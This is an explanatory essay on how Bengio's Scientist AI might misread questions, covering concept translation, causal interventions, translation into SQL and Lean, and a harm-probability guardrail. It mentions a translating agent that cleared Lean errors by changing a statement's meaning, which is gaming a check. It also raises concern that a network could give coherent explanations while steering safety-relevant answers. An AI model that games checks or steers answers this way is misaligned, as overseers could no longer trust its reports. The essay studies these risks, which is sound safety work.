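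Many human concepts don't satisfy redundancy. For example, a woman's diary may reveal that she meant to deceive a man, while his memory of their conversation doesn't. A comment on the LessWrong post *Natural Latents* makes a similar point, that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't come close to determining. A reply there adds that the theorem isn't robust if the two models' predictions agree only approximately, although there are partial workarounds. This lack of robustness is a serious limitation for Scientist AI, because the Predictor is most useful when its predictions are better than ours.

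Wentworth and Lorell had also hoped to prove that whenever a looser, probabilistic kind of natural latent exists, an exact kind does too. An update to their post *Natural Latents* reports a fatal flaw in their proof. The theorem about Alice and Bob doesn't depend on that proof, but it may apply to fewer cases than they hoped. Even where it applies, it guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't supply one.

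### Whether models develop human-like concepts anyway

Wentworth and Lorell think that different minds largely converge on the same concepts in practice. They point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, that researchers have found human-interpretable features inside neural networks, and that people have successfully merged separate networks. They also cite a 2024 paper in which Huh and colleagues found that more capable vision and language models tend to agree more about which items are similar, although the agreement reached only about 0.16 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

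Most of the evidence about networks comes from systems that learned from human text and pictures, so they may share concepts because those concepts are common to their training data. The Predictor would also learn from human records, which is mildly reassuring for everyday subjects but less so for questions where it would have to go beyond what people have written.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of efforts to build superhuman AI, expects much less overlap and has called AI thinking "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, describes an extreme version of this view, in which a faithful translation of a human concept might be too long to fit inside the system. Wentworth gives about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about alien concepts.

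The first reply to that post, apparently by Yudkowsky, is more moderate. It says that an AI might well have distinct thoughts about electrons, but that larger differences are likely in concepts that depend on the thinker's own internals. For example, an AI for which nothing takes effort may have no category for "easy to understand". According to the reply, human values also depend on the thinker's internals in this way.

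Another commenter objects that a system has to represent people's values to predict people. This is plausible for the Predictor too, since it has to explain what people say. But a variable for what people would call "easy to understand" describes people's reactions. That may be enough to tell us whether a text is easy to understand, but we want to know more than people's reactions when we ask whether a diamond is in a vault.

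### What stays outside language in Scientist AI

Scientist AI avoids part of the translation problem by giving its variables human names from the start, whereas Christiano, Cotra and Xu's reporter has to match words to unlabeled features learned in training. Bengio and colleagues describe named variables as a partial answer to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

The language can express unfamiliar concepts because a statement can define new terms. One causal model can also include overlapping theories, such as physics and chemistry. It could therefore include "The server failed first in the Sun's frame" and "The server failed first in the Earth's frame" as separate statements. But an English name doesn't determine which frame the plain sentence "The server failed first" refers to.

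The Predictor also computes with unnamed numerical features between its input and output, and it can answer a query without the Explainer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that non-verbal representations could contain beliefs that no statement in the system expresses. For example, the network might detect a pattern in laboratory records that raises its estimate of the probability that a compound is toxic from 0.02 to 0.3. If no available statement describes the pattern, the user gets the new estimate without the reason for it.

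When the Explainer does give reasons, training penalizes inconsistent probabilities, so a plausible explanation that doesn't support its conclusion should raise the loss. This penalty applies only to reasons the Explainer puts into words. Bengio and colleagues are mainly concerned that the network could give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They argue that this would take coordinated errors, which training is unlikely to produce, and that their safety guarantees therefore don't require a full solution to the problem. Their argument doesn't cover an isolated mistake about one compound, which a chemist might have caught if the system could have described the pattern behind its answer.

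## Questions about interventions and counterfactuals

A chemist who learns that a compound is probably toxic may then ask what would happen if she replaced one of its atoms. Her question is about the effect of a change, and the model can answer such questions wrongly even when its concepts match her words exactly.

### Seeing and doing

Hernán and Robins (2024) note in *Causal Inference* that carrying a lighter predicts lung cancer. But handing out lighters wouldn't give anyone cancer. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes the two cases. $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of $y$ when we see that $x$ is true. $P(y \mid do(x))$ is the probability of $y$ when an outside intervention makes $x$ true without changing anything that doesn't depend on $x$.

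Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of adults smoke, that 80% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers carry a lighter, and that 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers get lung cancer. Two thirds of the people with lighters are then smokers, so

$$P(\text{cancer} \mid \text{lighter}) = \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.10 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.01 = 0.07$$

Giving everyone a lighter doesn't change who smokes, so

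$$P(\text{cancer} \mid do(\text{lighter})) = 0.2 \times 0.10 + 0.8 \times 0.01 = 0.028$$

In a causal model, each variable has its own equation, and $do(x)$ replaces the equation for $x$ with a fixed value. Without the equation that links lighters to smoking, a lighter is no longer evidence that its owner smokes.

An ordinary query to Scientist AI treats its context as something observed. If the context includes "Ann carries a lighter", the Predictor should take this as a sign that Ann smokes. Bengio and colleagues also require the Predictor to answer questions about interventions, written with $do()$, but they state this requirement only for the system's own released answers, such as the forecast of a bank run. They suggest training on examples in $do()$ notation and acknowledge that it isn't yet part of the formal language in which they define queries. Someone who types "If Ann carried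 a lighter, would she be more likely to get cancer?" could be asking what to infer from seeing Ann with a lighter or what would happen if she were made to carry one, and the code around the Predictor would have to specify which.

A forum post, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, raises the more basic objection that conditional probabilities alone can't show what causes what. A commenter replies that a model can also learn from people's causal language, which is usually right. Many records also describe experiments, in which somebody changed something from outside.

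Users can use this by describing an experiment in the question. "A coin toss decided that Ann would carry a lighter" is an ordinary statement and needs no special notation. Since the coin toss has nothing to do with smoking, seeing and doing give the same answer, 0.028.

### Two ways to raise cholesterol

The $do()$ notation must set something definite. Total cholesterol is the sum of several kinds, including LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which doctors have long regarded as protective. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) uses a simplified example with hypothetical numbers to show what goes wrong when the thing being set is ambiguous.

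| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

A patient with low HDL and low LDL has a risk of 0.4. Raising her total cholesterol to medium would reduce her risk to 0.1 if the rise came from HDL, but double it to 0.8 if it came from LDL. So the question "What would her risk be if her total cholesterol were medium?" has no answer until someone specifies which of the two rises, or the probability of each. If a treatment raises LDL with probability $m$ and HDL otherwise, her risk is $0.1 + 0.7m$. At $m = 3/7$ this equals 0.4, so the treatment would seem to have no effect on average, although it would help some patients and harm others.

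The corresponding question about seeing does have an answer. In the example, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other. So 12% of people have medium total cholesterol because of HDL and 32% because of LDL, and the risk among all of them is

$$\frac{0.12 \times 0.1 + 0.32 \times 0.8}{0.44} \approx 0.61$$

This number describes people who already have medium cholesterol. A Predictor that gave it to the patient would be right about her only if her treatment happened to use the two routes in the same proportions as in that group.

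Spirtes and Scheines consider four responses: give the whole range of answers, average them using a prior over the ways of changing cholesterol, say "can't tell", or give one of the possible answers without qualification. They call the last response misleading, and point out that a randomized trial would produce it, because the results wouldn't show that they depended on how the trial changed cholesterol. Something like this seems to have happened in early diet experiments. According to *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), some found that higher total cholesterol reduced heart disease, and others found the opposite. The experimenters could all have reported their results correctly, but in Scientist AI their conclusions would be conflicting claims about one variable.

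Averaging is harder to justify here than for the doctor who asked whether a new drug was more effective. A doctor asking that usually has a comparison in mind, which the system can try to infer, but someone who asks about total cholesterol may not know that there are two kinds. More data on the total alone wouldn't help. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that a model containing only total cholesterol and heart disease may predict interventions wrongly, whichever variable it treats as the cause.

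Whether a question is ambiguous in this way also depends on the outcome it asks about. In a second example from Spirtes and Scheines, both routes to medium cholesterol give a heart disease risk of 0.3, so the patient's question has one answer. But another disease depends only on HDL, and its probability is 0.9 by one route and 0.2 by the other. VanderWeele (2018) calls a hypothetical intervention well defined for a particular outcome and population if, under that intervention, each person would have a single outcome or a single probability distribution over outcomes.

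Tests of causal reasoning can avoid the problem by fully specifying each question. CLadder, a 2023 collection of 10,000 questions by Zhijing Jin and colleagues, tells models to imagine a world that contains only the causes it lists, so that each question has one correct answer. A model could answer all of them correctly and still respond to the cholesterol patient's underspecified question with a single number.

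### Does water kill?

The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán asked "Does water kill?" in the title of a 2016 paper. Fresh water is normally harmless, but drinking from London's Broad Street pump during the 1854 cholera outbreak could be fatal. Hernán advises adding details to a causal question until "no meaningful vagueness remains".

This advice relies on an assumption called consistency, which holds that if someone actually received a treatment, their outcome is the one they would have had if we had given it to them. The assumption can fail when one name covers several treatments. Hernán and Robins imagine a man called Zeus who gains 20 kg between the ages of 35 and 40. In one universe he gains it by exercising less and has a fatal heart attack at 49. In another he gains it by eating more and has no fatal heart attack before 50. "Zeus gains 20 kg" therefore doesn't determine whether he has a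 fatal heart attack before 50, and data about people who gained weight in one way may not apply to those who gained it in another.

Hernán and Robins don't ask for complete precision. A question about running needn't specify whether people run clockwise around the park, because experts agree that the direction makes no difference. The experts could be wrong, so deciding which details matter requires knowledge of the world as well as of the language. Some details are easy to overlook. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives the example of time spent on daily activities, which must add up to 24 hours. "What if she exercised for another hour a day?" therefore doesn't specify what she would give up, and an hour less sleep could have a different effect from an hour less television.

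Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, holds that obesity has a well-defined effect even though diet and exercise have effects of their own. He takes $do(\text{obesity})$ to mean the smallest change that makes someone obese, as if fat were added directly while diet and exercise stayed the same. We can ask how tire pressure affects the bumpiness of a ride without saying how the pressure changed. Pearl argues that if the method of changing a variable always mattered, even blood pressure would have no well-defined effect on the body. He also treats consistency as a theorem rather than an assumption, because he takes the cause to be the state itself and not the method of producing it.

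Pearl's reply works for diet and exercise, which are distinct from body fat even though they change it. It works less well for total cholesterol, because nothing can raise a sum without raising one of its parts. Obesity may have this problem too. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, a commentary in defense of precise questions, points out that losing weight from the waist and from the hips seems to have different consequences. Pearl accepts that a full description of obesity would include many factors, and that an instruction such as "paint the wall red or blue" gives a range of values unless we add assumptions. The two sides therefore disagree less about sums like total cholesterol than about whether a state can be a cause when nobody has said how to change it.

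A causal claim can be informative even when the cause is loosely specified. In *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016) object that requiring well-specified human interventions would restrict science too much. Heat waves cause deaths, although nobody can stop one, and researchers regarded high cholesterol as a cause of heart disease long before statins could lower it effectively. Hernán and Robins agree that an intervention can be well defined before anyone can carry it out.

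A range can also be enough for a decision. If every realistic way of quitting smoking lowers a woman's risk of lung cancer by between 4 and 9 percentage points, she doesn't need to specify a method to learn that quitting would help. The cholesterol patient's range, from 0.1 to 0.8, includes her present risk of 0.4, so it doesn't show whether the change would help.

Hernán and Robins warn that when an analysis doesn't state its intervention, it may imply one that nobody would propose. For example, a simple comparison of death rates in obese and non-obese people at age 40 corresponds to making obese people thin overnight. If a user planning a diet asks what would happen "if they lost weight", an answer based on that comparison could be badly wrong.

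### The nearest world

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. David Lewis proposed that "If A were true, C would be true" is true if C holds in the possible worlds (ways the world could be) where A holds that are most similar to the actual world.

Under this rule, consistency always holds, because no world is more similar to the actual world than the actual world itself. But Hernán and Robins note that when A is false, the nearest world is always somewhat ill-defined. Suppose the world where the patient's LDL rises and the one where her HDL rises are equally near. Then "If her total cholesterol were medium, her risk would be higher" is false, and so is the same sentence with "lower" in place of "higher".

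The rule also depends on what counts as similar. Kit Fine objected in 1975 that it seems to give the wrong result for "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war". A world where he presses the button but the wire fails is much more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis replied in 1979 that an exact match with our history up to shortly before the change matters a great deal, while a rough resemblance afterwards matters little or not at all. The faulty wire requires another departure from the laws of nature, and it still wouldn't make later history match ours exactly, since Nixon would remember pressing the button.

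People don't always reason this way. Suppose a barometer in Montreal read high this morning, the day stayed dry, and someone says, "If the barometer had read low this morning, it would have rained." On Lewis's standard reading, we keep the morning's weather and change only the instrument, perhaps by giving it a sticky needle, so the sentence is false. On a backtracking reading, we reason from the instrument back to its cause. The barometer would have read low only if the air pressure had been low, and then it would probably have rained, so the sentence is true, or at least probable. Someone explaining what barometers are for would intend the second reading.

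The $do()$ notation excludes backtracking, because Bengio and colleagues require that adding a $do()$ to the context change only the Predictor's estimates about the future, not those about the past. This requirement is sensible for forecasts that the system is about to release, but it would make the system misinterpret the person explaining barometers.

Putting the counterfactual in the ordinary context causes a different problem, because it can contradict the data. If the dataset records a high barometer reading this morning, the context "The barometer read low this morning" contradicts that measurement. A model that detected the contradiction would assign the context and the data a joint probability of zero, so Bayes' rule would give no answer.

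When the dataset contains only people's claims about an event, Bayes' rule gives an answer, but it may answer a different question. The philosopher Ernest Adams compared two sentences about President Kennedy's assassination. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is clearly true, since somebody shot him. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is doubtful. Suppose a historian wants to know about the second sentence, so she enters "Oswald did not kill Kennedy" as context and asks whether someone killed Kennedy. The Predictor still has all the records of the assassination, so it should answer close to 1, which is correct for the first sentence.

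Pearl's causal models can handle the second sentence in three steps: estimate the background conditions from everything known about the actual events, replace the equation for what Oswald did, and recalculate what follows. Bengio and colleagues' models contain the necessary equations and background variables, but their definition of a query gives users no direct way to request this calculation. A user could still ask for the probability of the whole counterfactual sentence, which would have its own variable. The Predictor would then have to learn from human usage when people intend backtracking.

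### Setting one sentence but not its paraphrase

In Scientist AI, an intervention could change one sentence and leave another with the same meaning unchanged. According to Bengio and colleagues, their framework doesn't handle logical constraints natively, so a model in which mass in kilograms determines mass in pounds is indistinguishable from one in which pounds determine kilograms. They expect to need a formalism that handles constraints better, but leave it for later work.

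Suppose an 8 kg parcel is on a shelf that breaks if it holds 10 kg or more. Let A be "The parcel weighs at least 10 kg" and B be "The parcel weighs at least 22.05 pounds", which is the same claim apart from rounding. Suppose also that the equation for the shelf refers to A.

| | Set A to true | Set B to true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A determines B | B becomes true and the shelf breaks | A stays false and the shelf holds |
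| B determines A | B stays false and the shelf breaks | A becomes true and the shelf breaks |

Two of the four results describe an impossible parcel, which is heavy enough in one unit and too light in the other. Both models fit every record equally well. A system that considered the two models equally likely would put the probability that the shelf breaks at 1 if the user asked in kilograms and 0.5 if the user asked in pounds. More data couldn't correct this, because nobody can change a parcel's weight in pounds without changing it in kilograms. The problem doesn't arise for seeing, since learning that either sentence is true shows that the other is true too.

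*Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) adds rules that exclude impossible combinations of values. In its example, the temperature is 35°C and a patient gets heatstroke at 40°C. If we set the Fahrenheit variable to 104, which equals 40°C, while the Celsius variable keeps its own equation, no solution exists. The paper therefore introduces an operation that disconnects the Celsius variable from its equation. The rule linking the two scales then sets the Celsius variable to 40, and the patient gets heatstroke.

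The result of changing total cholesterol depends on which parts the user disconnects. If only LDL is disconnected, it changes by the full amount. If every part is disconnected, many solutions exist, and the question is ambiguous in the way Spirtes and Scheines described. Beckers and colleagues provide a notation for specifying which parts to disconnect, but the user still has to choose them.

Designers can write down the rule relating pounds to kilograms, but not a rule for every pair of related sentences. "Ann quit smoking" and "Ann gave up cigarettes" are nearly equivalent, but Ann might have switched to a pipe. Contradictions also cause problems. If an intervention makes "Tom is single" true, it has to make "Tom is married" false. But Tom could be single because he divorced, his wife died or he never married, and how likely he is to have children depends on which of these happened. Keeping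 the sentences consistent therefore again requires choosing how the change came about.

A capable Predictor might learn most of these connections from records of what people do, since adding books to a parcel increases its weight in both units. Bengio and colleagues propose testing whether answers stay the same when the wording changes. Those tests should include questions with $do()$, because a Predictor could treat two sentences as equivalent when one is observed but not when one is set by an intervention.

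The same risk applies to the system's own forecasts. "The system put the chance of a bank run at 70%" is an English paraphrase of the formal name for a released answer. Suppose savers in the model react to the English sentence, but setting the formal name leaves that sentence false. The Predictor would then miss a bank run that its own forecast caused, and the guardrail that checks whether releasing the forecast is safe might miss it too.

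Asking about an action instead of a state avoids much of this. "Someone adds 3 kg of books to the parcel at noon" specifies how the weight changes, and the change applies in both units. For medical questions, Hernán and Robins recommend describing the randomized trial that would answer them, including who takes part, what each group does, when it starts and how long it lasts. The question about weight loss could become "If 10,000 obese non-smokers aged 40 were assigned by coin toss to a specified diet or to their usual one, fewer people in the diet group would die within ten years". This version specifies how people would try to lose weight and what the diet is compared with, even if nobody ever runs the trial.

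## Translating questions into formal languages and written criteria

Describing a trial makes a question about dieting more exact, but the question is still in English, and a word such as "obese" could still mean several things. Another option, called semantic parsing, is to translate the question into a formal language, in which every expression has exact truth conditions. A translator (nowadays usually a language model) writes the formal expression, and a program called an engine evaluates it. The engine never receives the original question, so it can correctly evaluate an expression that doesn't mean what the person asking meant.

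### One question, two database queries

Semantic parsing is especially useful for databases, where the formal language is usually SQL. Saparina and Lapata (2024), in *AMBROSIA*, a collection of ambiguous database questions, give the example "What activities does each gym offer?" Suppose a table called `offers` contains four rows:

| gym | activity |
| --- | --- |
| North | yoga |
| North | spinning |
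| South | yoga |
| South | boxing |

Someone choosing a gym probably wants a list for each one. This query returns all four rows:

```sql
SELECT gym, activity FROM offers;
```

Someone who wants a class they can attend at any gym is asking what the gyms have in common. This query returns only yoga:

```sql
SELECT activity FROM offers
GROUP BY activity
HAVING COUNT(DISTINCT gym) =
       (SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT gym) FROM offers);
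```

Both queries run without errors, but the second counts only gyms that appear in the table, a choice the question leaves open. If a third gym offered nothing, the query would still return yoga, even though not every gym would offer it. A reader who knows SQL can see this choice in the query, whereas a system that answered the question directly might make the same choice without leaving a trace.

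In 2024, Llama 3-70B, the best model Saparina and Lapata tested, found 31% of the correct queries for ambiguous questions and 66% for unambiguous ones. Models often gave a query for only one reading of an ambiguous question. Current models are far stronger, but as the ABISS test showed, they still tend to choose a default reading.

The best-known general tests are Spider, from 2018, and BIRD, from 2023. BIRD scores a model by whether its query returns the same result as a human-written reference query. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, had SQL experts check reference queries. They found errors in 52.8% of the 498 examples in a widely used part of BIRD, and in 62.8% of the 121 examples with public answers in a version of Spider's successor, Spider 2.0. These figures count ambiguous questions as errors. In one example, the question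 asks about enrollment in grades 1 through 12, but the reference query uses a column for K-12, which includes kindergarten.

Jin and Zhu then corrected 100 BIRD examples and retested 16 open-source systems. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. The old and new rankings were only weakly correlated, so scores on the uncorrected tests are a poor guide to how well today's models translate questions. A model can lose points on those tests for translating a question more accurately than the person who wrote the reference.

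### Mathematics as the best case

Mathematical terms already have exact definitions, so mathematics should be easier to translate than most subjects. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and a small program called its kernel checks every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes how quickly AI has taken over the translation. A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

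The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement is the one somebody meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, illustrates this with a false version of Fermat's theorem:

$$\forall\, a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}:\quad n \ge 3 \;\Rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

If the theorem that no two positive cubes add up to a cube is translated into Lean as a statement about all natural numbers, it becomes false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean accepts the translation as a well-formed statement, but nobody could prove it, so the mistake would soon be noticed. A mistranslation that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof can then succeed without exposing the mistake.

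Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often translations into Lean go wrong. They tested 227 statements from university textbooks and accepted a translation if it compiled and two language models agreed that it kept the meaning. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% also passed the meaning check. Of the 67 translations that compiled but failed that check, human reviewers confirmed errors in 54, or 23.8% of all 227 statements.

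One failed translation concerned a set of matrices closed under products and inverses. Such a set should contain the identity matrix. But Lean's main library, Mathlib, defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the translated conditions without containing the identity.

Access to Lean's error messages raised the share of the agent's translations that compiled by 49 percentage points on average, but 22 of those points were translations that failed the test of meaning. The agent could get rid of an error by changing what the statement meant.

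Newer models seem to do much better. GPT-5.2, acting as the only judge, accepted 83.3% of the translations by each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A closer review by other AI models attributed only 4 of the 54 rejections to translation errors. Nobody reviewed the accepted translations, so they may contain errors too.

Better translation also makes automatic checking less informative. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of good translations and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones. If 30% of a system's translations are bad, 79% of the translations the judge rejects are actually bad. If only 1% are bad, that figure falls to 8%, so a person reviewing the rejections will mostly find good translations.

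### Repairing what someone wrote

A faithful translation sometimes has to add something the writer left out. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the textbook sentence "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum". This is literally false because the empty set is compact and a function on it has no maximum. By the paper's standard, a Lean version is faithful only if it adds the condition that the set isn't empty.

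The same kind of repair can be a mistake. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. When a student forgot to transpose a matrix (swap its rows and columns), the line could not compile because the sizes didn't match, so the system corrected it despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for about 2% of correct steps and 19% of incorrect ones.

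In both cases the repair turns a faulty sentence into a good one, but only one repair is faithful, because only one matches what the writer meant. This matters for a system that answers questions, because a user who has misunderstood something most needs an answer to the question she meant, and a translator may replace it with a more sensible one without telling her.

Software can catch some mistranslations without any information about the intended meaning. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five Lean tests and their variants. The checks proved that 398 of the findings were real defects, such as a statement with a counterexample, or one whose conditions contradict each other so that anything follows from them. The variants overlap, so 398 out of 10,000 isn't an error rate. These checks can't detect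 a true and sensible statement that means something different from the original problem.

### Checking the statements of major results

On November 20th, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function called $\zeta$, which is closely connected with the prime numbers. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of it. In ordinary notation, for every complex number $s$,

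$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\},\quad s \ne 1 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The first formal version didn't include the condition $s \ne 1$. Mathematically, $\zeta$ has no value at 1, but a function in Lean needs a value everywhere, so Mathlib's construction assigns one there. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) explain in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* that the first version would have been trivially false if this value had been 0. The value is about −0.98, so the omission did no harm.

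In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day after the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the proof and the statement. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement. Volunteers then put it in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the same as Mathlib's statement. People could therefore find out what had been proved by understanding one short statement and the library definitions behind it, without reading 17 million lines.

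Other results are harder to check in this way. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. According to Xena, 290 theorems came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader could easily assume so. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, currently takes more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, because the library lacks some of the necessary definitions.

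The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. According to Xena, no human is known to have carefully checked them all, and the existence of a proof is by far the best evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense because a wrong definition of one of the groups would probably leave the list incomplete and the theorem false. But a proof doesn't provide this evidence when a mistake would make a statement weaker.

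### Programs that return probabilities

A database query returns whatever is in the table, and a Lean proof shows for certain that a statement is true. But most questions for Scientist AI concern things that nobody has recorded or proved. In 2023 Lionel Wong and colleagues proposed translating language into probabilistic programs, which describe how chance and causes produce events. A language model translates each remark into a condition on the program and each question into a query, and an inference engine calculates the probability of each possible answer.

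One of their examples is a tug-of-war tournament. In a simplified version, every player has a fixed strength and the stronger player always wins. "Ann beat Bob" becomes the condition that Ann's strength is greater than Bob's. To translate "Is Ann strong?", the model has to choose a cutoff. Let $t$ be the share of players she must outrank to count as strong. If Ann and Bob are otherwise random players, then

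$$P(\text{Ann is strong} \mid \text{Ann beat Bob}) = 1 - t^2$$

The answer is 0.75 if "strong" means stronger than half the players, and 0.19 if it means in the top tenth. The threshold appears in the program as 0.5 or 0.9, so anyone who reads the program can see it and change it.

The program also contains assumptions about the world, such as that strength alone decides a match. In 2025 Wong, Katherine Collins and colleagues had a language model write a new program for each situation it read about. On stories about sports, the programs' answers matched people's judgments better than the language model's own answers did. Agreement with people is reasonable evidence that the programs captured what the stories meant, but weaker evidence that the probabilities were right.

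### Formal safety specifications and what they leave out

Formal languages are also attractive for safety, because they could make it possible to prove things about an AI system's behavior. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Bengio, proposed a family of designs they called "guaranteed safe AI". Each has a world model that describes mathematically how actions affect the world, and a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the system's actions meet the specification according to the world model.

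An engineer can easily write "The pressure in the tank stays below 5 bar" as a formal specification, but "Nobody gets hurt" requires formal definitions of a person and an injury, and proposed formal definitions of harm are controversial. Like Lean's kernel, the verifier can certify that a system meets a specification that leaves out something important. A weak specification is easier to satisfy, so a successful proof wouldn't reveal the omission.

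A critic of Scientist AI makes the broader objection that it may be impossible to build a formal language that can describe the real world, which researchers have tried to do for decades. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project began encoding common sense in logic in 1984, yet today's AI systems still learn most of their common sense from text. The gym database avoids this difficulty only because someone had already decided what counts as an activity and recorded it, and a query could not find the friendliest gym if the table had no column for friendliness.

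The objection is strong against a plan to formalize everything, but Scientist AI doesn't depend on such a plan. Bengio and colleagues allow statements in English, mathematics and code, so the designers could formalize statements about the pressure in a tank and leave statements about friendliness in English. Only the formalized statements would then have exact truth conditions, and the words that are hardest to define, such as "harm", would probably remain in English.

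### Written criteria and the suit dispute

Forecasters often formalize a question only partly, keeping it in English but adding resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding the answer. On prediction markets, where people bet on such questions, a lot of money can depend on these rules.

Polymarket, one of the largest of these markets, took bets in 2025 on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. He had worn military-style clothes throughout the war with Russia. When a reporter asked why he wasn't wearing a suit, he said he would wear a "костюм" once the war was over. Polymarket Guide's *Market Overview* describes a bet on the suit as essentially a bet on peace, and notes that the Ukrainian word can also mean a uniform or a matching outfit.

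Under the rules in Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?*, the answer was yes if authentic photos or video of him in a suit were both taken and released between May 22nd and June 30th, Eastern Time. The decision would be based on "a consensus of credible reporting". The rules covered time zones and AI-generated images but didn't define "suit".

On June 24th Zelenskyy attended a NATO event in a jacket and trousers that appeared to be cut from the same fabric, but Protos' *Polymarket suitgate* describes the shape as less traditional than classic Western tailoring. 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit* reports that a community-run Polymarket account announced he had worn a suit. The market first resolved to yes on July 1st, and someone disputed the result.

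Polymarket leaves such disputes to UMA, a system in which holders of a digital token vote on the answer. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* reports that 93.25% of the vote went to "No Suit" and 5.44% to "Yes". The market resolved to "No" on July 8th, after $242 million of trading. That total counts a share again each time someone resells it, so the losses were probably much smaller.

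Some traders accused large token holders of manipulating the vote, but according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, UMA had already ruled in May that a similar outfit wasn't a suit. Shares in "Yes" never traded above 20 cents in the final stretch, so traders were probably forecasting the vote rather than only judging the photographs. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) explains that UMA takes tokens from those who vote incorrectly. Because the vote itself decides what is correct, voters also had a reason to forecast it.

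By Chalmers's test, this dispute looks mostly verbal. Both sides could see the same jacket and trousers, and without the word "suit" they would have had little to argue about except what reporters had called the outfit. A rule requiring a matching jacket and trousers would have favored yes, while one requiring a conventional business suit would have favored no. Either rule would have left some outfits borderline, but traders could have known before they bet which answer this outfit was likely to get.

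Scientist AI could use written criteria too. Code around the Predictor could rewrite a user's question more precisely and show her both versions. If the question is translated into a formal language that she can't read, she needs a translation back into English, which can also introduce errors. Of the 40 unfaithful translations in *LeanSide*, four involved errors in translating Lean back to English.

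The Predictor could also help check a translation. Suppose it gives the user's original sentence a probability of 0.4 and the precise version 0.05. If these probabilities are coherent, the inequality used earlier for rain in Montreal implies at least a 35% chance that one version is true and the other false. The code should then ask the user which version she meant. Equal probabilities are less informative, because two sentences about different things can both have a probability of 0.4.

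## Asking for the probability of harm

In Scientist AI, before the code around the Predictor releases an answer, it queries the Predictor for the probability of a harm event, $H$, and the result determines whether the user sees the answer. The Predictor can misinterpret $H$ as it can any other statement. This guardrail has to act before anyone can dispute the interpretation, whereas the traders who bet on Zelenskyy's suit could argue about the word "suit" afterwards.

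### The rule for withholding an answer

Suppose the code is considering whether to release the number $q$ in reply to a user's question. Bengio and colleagues have the Predictor estimate the probability of $H$ twice, once supposing that the code releases $q$ and once supposing that it returns "noprediction". Both suppositions are interventions, and unlike raising someone's cholesterol, releasing a particular number is a fairly exact one. The code withholds the answer if

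$$\operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{release } q) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{no prediction}) \ge \alpha$$

where the designers choose the threshold $\alpha$, and $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is called the log-odds of $p$. The log-odds are 0 when $p$ is 0.5 and negative when $p$ is lower. Adding 1 to them multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so the rule responds to proportional changes. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 adds 4.6, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 adds only 0.04, although both are about one percentage point. This makes the rule sensitive to rare disasters.

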